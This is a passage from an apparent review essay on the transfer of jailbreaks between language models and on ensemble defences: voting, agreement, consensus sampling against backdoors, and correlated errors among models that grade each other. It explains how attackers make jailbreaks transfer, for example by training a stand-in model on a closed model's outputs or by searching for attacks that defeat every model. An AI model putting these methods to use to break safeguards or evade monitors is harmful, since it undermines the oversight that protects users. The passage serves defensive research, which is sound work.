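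The fine-tuning in this study was light, a single pass over each dataset, and heavier changes may break more attacks. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images which jailbreak a base model often fail on fully fine-tuned versions of it. But the paper also finds images that do transfer, by randomly changing part of the base model during the search. Attackers used the same idea against randomized image classifiers. In both studies, fine-tuning hinders an attack copied from the base model much more than one whose author expected the fine-tuning.

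Tan and colleagues also tested a defense that uses a secret key. Before fine-tuning, the defender uses the key to reorder and rescale the model's internal numbers without changing any of its answers. On four base models, this cut the transfer attack's success rate from 67–89 percent to 18–31 percent, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. The reduced rate is about the same as the one-in-four chance of guessing two bits.

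This is the closest analogue to a diversifying compiler, and it has the same flaw as Cohen's criterion for equivalent programs. Until fine-tuning starts, the rearranged model gives the same output as the original for every input, including attacks. The key can help only by changing the result of fine-tuning. Reordering alone shouldn't do that, because the order of the model's internal units doesn't affect training, so the benefit presumably comes from the rescaling. A defender might get the same benefit by changing the training settings. The attacker in this test also couldn't query the defended model, whereas anyone with an account can query most deployed models.

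### Separately trained models

Tan measured how often strings tuned on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, worked on other models. The rate was 40 percent on descendants of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6 percent on descendants of Llama 2 13B, which has the same design and developer but almost twice as many weights. On models from other developers, the rate was between 3 and 22 percent.

These rates partly measure how robust each target is, since Llama 2 13B was also the hardest to attack directly and Baichuan2 the easiest. They therefore don't show that combining a model with a larger one from the same family is safer than combining it with an unrelated model. No study here trained one design twice from different random starting points, which would isolate the effect of separate training.

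The results are again different for the attack designed to transfer. When it was built on one base model and tried on descendants of another, it often succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, although the average was only about 37 percent when Llama 2 13B was the source. In 2023, when Zou and colleagues popularized transferable strings, a defender could reasonably hope that attacks would transfer between developers' models only by luck. The newer figures suggest that attackers can make this happen deliberately. But these figures come from small open models far behind the best current systems, and transfer rates between the best systems could be quite different.

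### Why attacks transfer

Shared training data is one likely cause. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models learn similar associations, including which phrases make a request sound legitimate. The effect of shared data is hard to isolate, and none of these studies varied only the training data.

The evidence is better for shared *representations*, the internal numbers a model computes for each piece of text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from three families, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, and measured how much two models' lists overlapped. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each.

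When two models had very similar representations, an attack's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. Results varied for dissimilar models, and some of those pairs also shared weaknesses. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. The study measured how well success on one model predicts success on another, so it doesn't give a transfer rate to compare with Tan's.

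This correlation could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the first model's own refusals to keep it safe. In the clearest of three cases, the overlap between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks that were strong on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated. Training on another model's outputs can therefore make two models share weaknesses, even if none of those outputs is harmful. An attacker can exploit this by training a stand-in for a closed model on that model's harmless answers.

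*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that attacks on a model's input text transfer to other models, while attacks that directly alter its internal numbers do not. This is compatible with Angell's result, because two models can represent the same prompts as similar while storing that information in different places. It weakens the case for defenses that scramble the storage, because an attack written in words doesn't depend on how the information is stored.

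### Routing, voting and agreement

An operator with several models can combine them in three ways:

- *Random routing* sends each request to one model, chosen at random. The attack has to beat the model drawn.
- A *majority vote* runs several models and does what most of them favor. The attack has to beat most of them.
- *Agreement* acts only if every model consents. The attack has to beat them all.

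Suppose there are five models, each of which fails on 10 percent of attacks and wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, and suppose for the moment that all these mistakes are independent. With failure rate *f*, the chance that an attack beats at least three of the five is

10*f*³(1 − *f*)² + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵

which is 0.86 percent for *f* = 0.1.

| Method | Model runs for each request | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
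| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random routing | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3 to 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Agreement | up to 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Routing adds almost no computation per request, though the operator has to keep all five models running. It stops an attack that works on a single model from working everywhere, but it doesn't lower the average success rate of attacks. As with a service that moves between platforms, an attacker who can resend the request will eventually reach the weak model, unless the operator assigns each user a fixed model.

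Voting seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. The operator can stop as soon as three models agree, so an ordinary request takes three runs instead of five. But two models rarely write the same paragraph, so the vote has to be on something narrower, such as whether to answer a request or whether an agent should send a particular payment.

Requiring agreement is the strictest rule and refuses nearly a quarter of legitimate requests. That share would be smaller if the models wrongly refused the same requests, which they may well do. A version that needs less computation puts a small model in front of a large one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a defender can use transfer by trying a suspicious request on the small model first. It opens with a jailbreak that worked on both a 70-billion-weight Llama and a model more than 500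 times smaller. This example is weak evidence for the approach, because nobody had trained the small model to refuse anything.

All of this assumes the five models are about equally good. Suppose one fails on 2 percent of attacks and the other four on 20 percent. Even if they fail independently, the majority vote fails on 3 percent, so the operator would do better to use the best model alone.

### When one attack defeats them all

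Now drop the assumption of independence. Let *c* be the share of attacks that defeat all five models for a shared reason. If each model still fails on a share *f* overall, its failure rate on the remaining attacks is *q* = (*f* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If those remaining failures are independent, the vote fails on

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *V*(*q*)

where *V* is the formula for the five-model vote above. With *f* at 10 percent, this gives:

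| Attacks that defeat all five for a shared reason | Random routing | Majority vote | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 10% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

With 8 percent shared failures, five models are barely better than one. Small amounts of sharing weaken agreement the most, since a single percentage point makes it a thousand times worse. Agreement then blocks hardly any more attacks than voting does but refuses far more harmless work, so it is no longer worth using.

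Kaya's figures show that, on real jailbreaks, an operator who ran Llama 3.2 3B alongside its compressed copy and answered only when both complied would have let through 31.5 percent of the prompts. The compressed copy alone let through 34.8 percent. If the two models had failed independently, the pair would have let through 15.6 percent. Tan's rates also apply to pairs, because they count a prompt only if it succeeds against both the source and the target. Under the same rule, a base model and its descendant would have let through 63 to 89 percent of the attacks designed to transfer.

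Even the last row of the table understates the risk, because it assumes that attacks arrive at random. An adaptive attacker will look for the shared 8 percent, which beat all five models every time, and use only those. The reach is therefore 1, however few such attacks there are. If one candidate in a thousand defeats every model, an attacker who tries a thousand different candidates has a 63 percent chance of finding one, and can then send it to everybody.

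Keeping the choice of models secret does little to change this. An operator who picks five models from a list of 20 has 15,504 possible combinations, or almost 14 bits of entropy, but an attacker whose attack works on most of the list doesn't need to guess which five were picked. Secrecy does help when the attack works on only a few models.

The usual statistics can hide shared failure. Xu and colleagues, whose survey supplied the jailbreak comparisons in the previous section, propose an index of how concentrated an attack's success is:

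Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

where αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model *i*. It equals 1 if the attack works on only one model, and 0.2 if it works equally well on five. But five models that fail on the same 10 percent of prompts get the same 0.2 as five that fail on different ones. To tell these apart, an operator has to record which models each individual prompt defeats and count how often it beats three or more. The next step is to let attackers work against the whole combination, since a prompt tuned on one model says little about what somebody could do who had all five in view.

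### Ordinary mistakes

Most research on shared failure concerns exam questions rather than attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
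| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same architecture. More surprisingly, accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model sold by Google and one sold by the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. An operator who bought both for diversity would have been in the same position as Geer's SNMP customers, whose separate products ran the same code.

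Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will be marked wrong together. The measure also covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often both miss the same question. This probably explains an apparent conflict with Nogueira's programming study, in which stronger models' failures overlapped less. Strong models can rarely fail together and still choose the same wrong answer when they do.

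Kim's group also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly assigned model, about 20 percent got none. Part of that gap is justified because some applicants are unsuitable, but the 20 models' choices clearly weren't independent.

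Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, independently, will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. The corrected score is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

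The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. The version Goel's group developed also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers, so a near-tie counts for less than a confident choice. By this score, too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

The researchers also found that models asked to grade free-form answers without a key gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5 72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71 percent of the time and the larger Llama 3.1 70B 67 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model that reviews another model's work will tend to approve the mistakes they share.

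The overlap in models' ordinary errors doesn't show how they will behave under attack. Two models could miss the same history questions and still refuse different jailbreaks, because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. Models with a low error correlation on exams could still fail together, because an attacker can search for the few weaknesses they share. Ordinary errors can suggest which models to avoid pairing, but testing a pair with attacks is the only way to find out whether it works as a defense.

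### Consensus sampling

A strict vote doesn't suit long answers, which never match word for word. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace it with a comparison of probabilities. The operator has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a limit of *R* rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer.
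2. Have every model calculate how likely it would have been to write exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After *R* failures, decline to answer.

If three models, two of them safe, give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the sampler accepts it 83 percent of the time. If the third model has been tampered with and is certain to write a program with a hidden flaw that the other two would almost never write, the sampler accepts that program with probability close to zero, even if nobody has spotted the flaw.

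For any prompt and any set of outputs considered unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance among the *s* safest models. This is because, in each round, the chance of producing a given answer is exactly the average of its *s* smallest probabilities, which can't be more than its average over the *s* safest models. Repeating this *R* times multiplies the chance by at most *R*.

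The drawback is that the sampler sometimes declines to answer. How often it declines depends on the *overlap* of the safe models. For two models, this is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of Δ, the sampler declines with probability at most (1 − Δ/2)^*R* after *R* rounds. For an overlap of 0.2, 22 rounds are enough to guarantee an answer at least 90 percent of the time. For an overlap of 0.002, it takes 2,302 rounds, each with a newly written answer and three probability calculations, and the limit on the risk also becomes 2,302 times looser.

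Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions are much more promising. Training models more differently should reduce their shared failures, which is the aim of this approach, but it will usually reduce their overlap too.

A small test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, though it declined 37 percent of prompts with one round and none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was as large as possible. The test confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't show how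 well it works with models from different developers.

The paper acknowledges that the method works better against *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers planted in one model, than against jailbreaks. If the safe models would misbehave on a trigger once in a million times, four rounds raise the limit to four in a million, and an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* models to get around it. But if a jailbreak works 30 percent of the time on even the two safest models, four rounds give a limit of 120 percent, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee assumes that no single input defeats every model.

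A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to reduce the refusals. In one version, a sampler that has run out of rounds returns one of its rejected answers with probability one half. This gives users more answers but loses the original guarantee. With a single round, for example, the sampler may return an answer that only the compromised model would ever have written.
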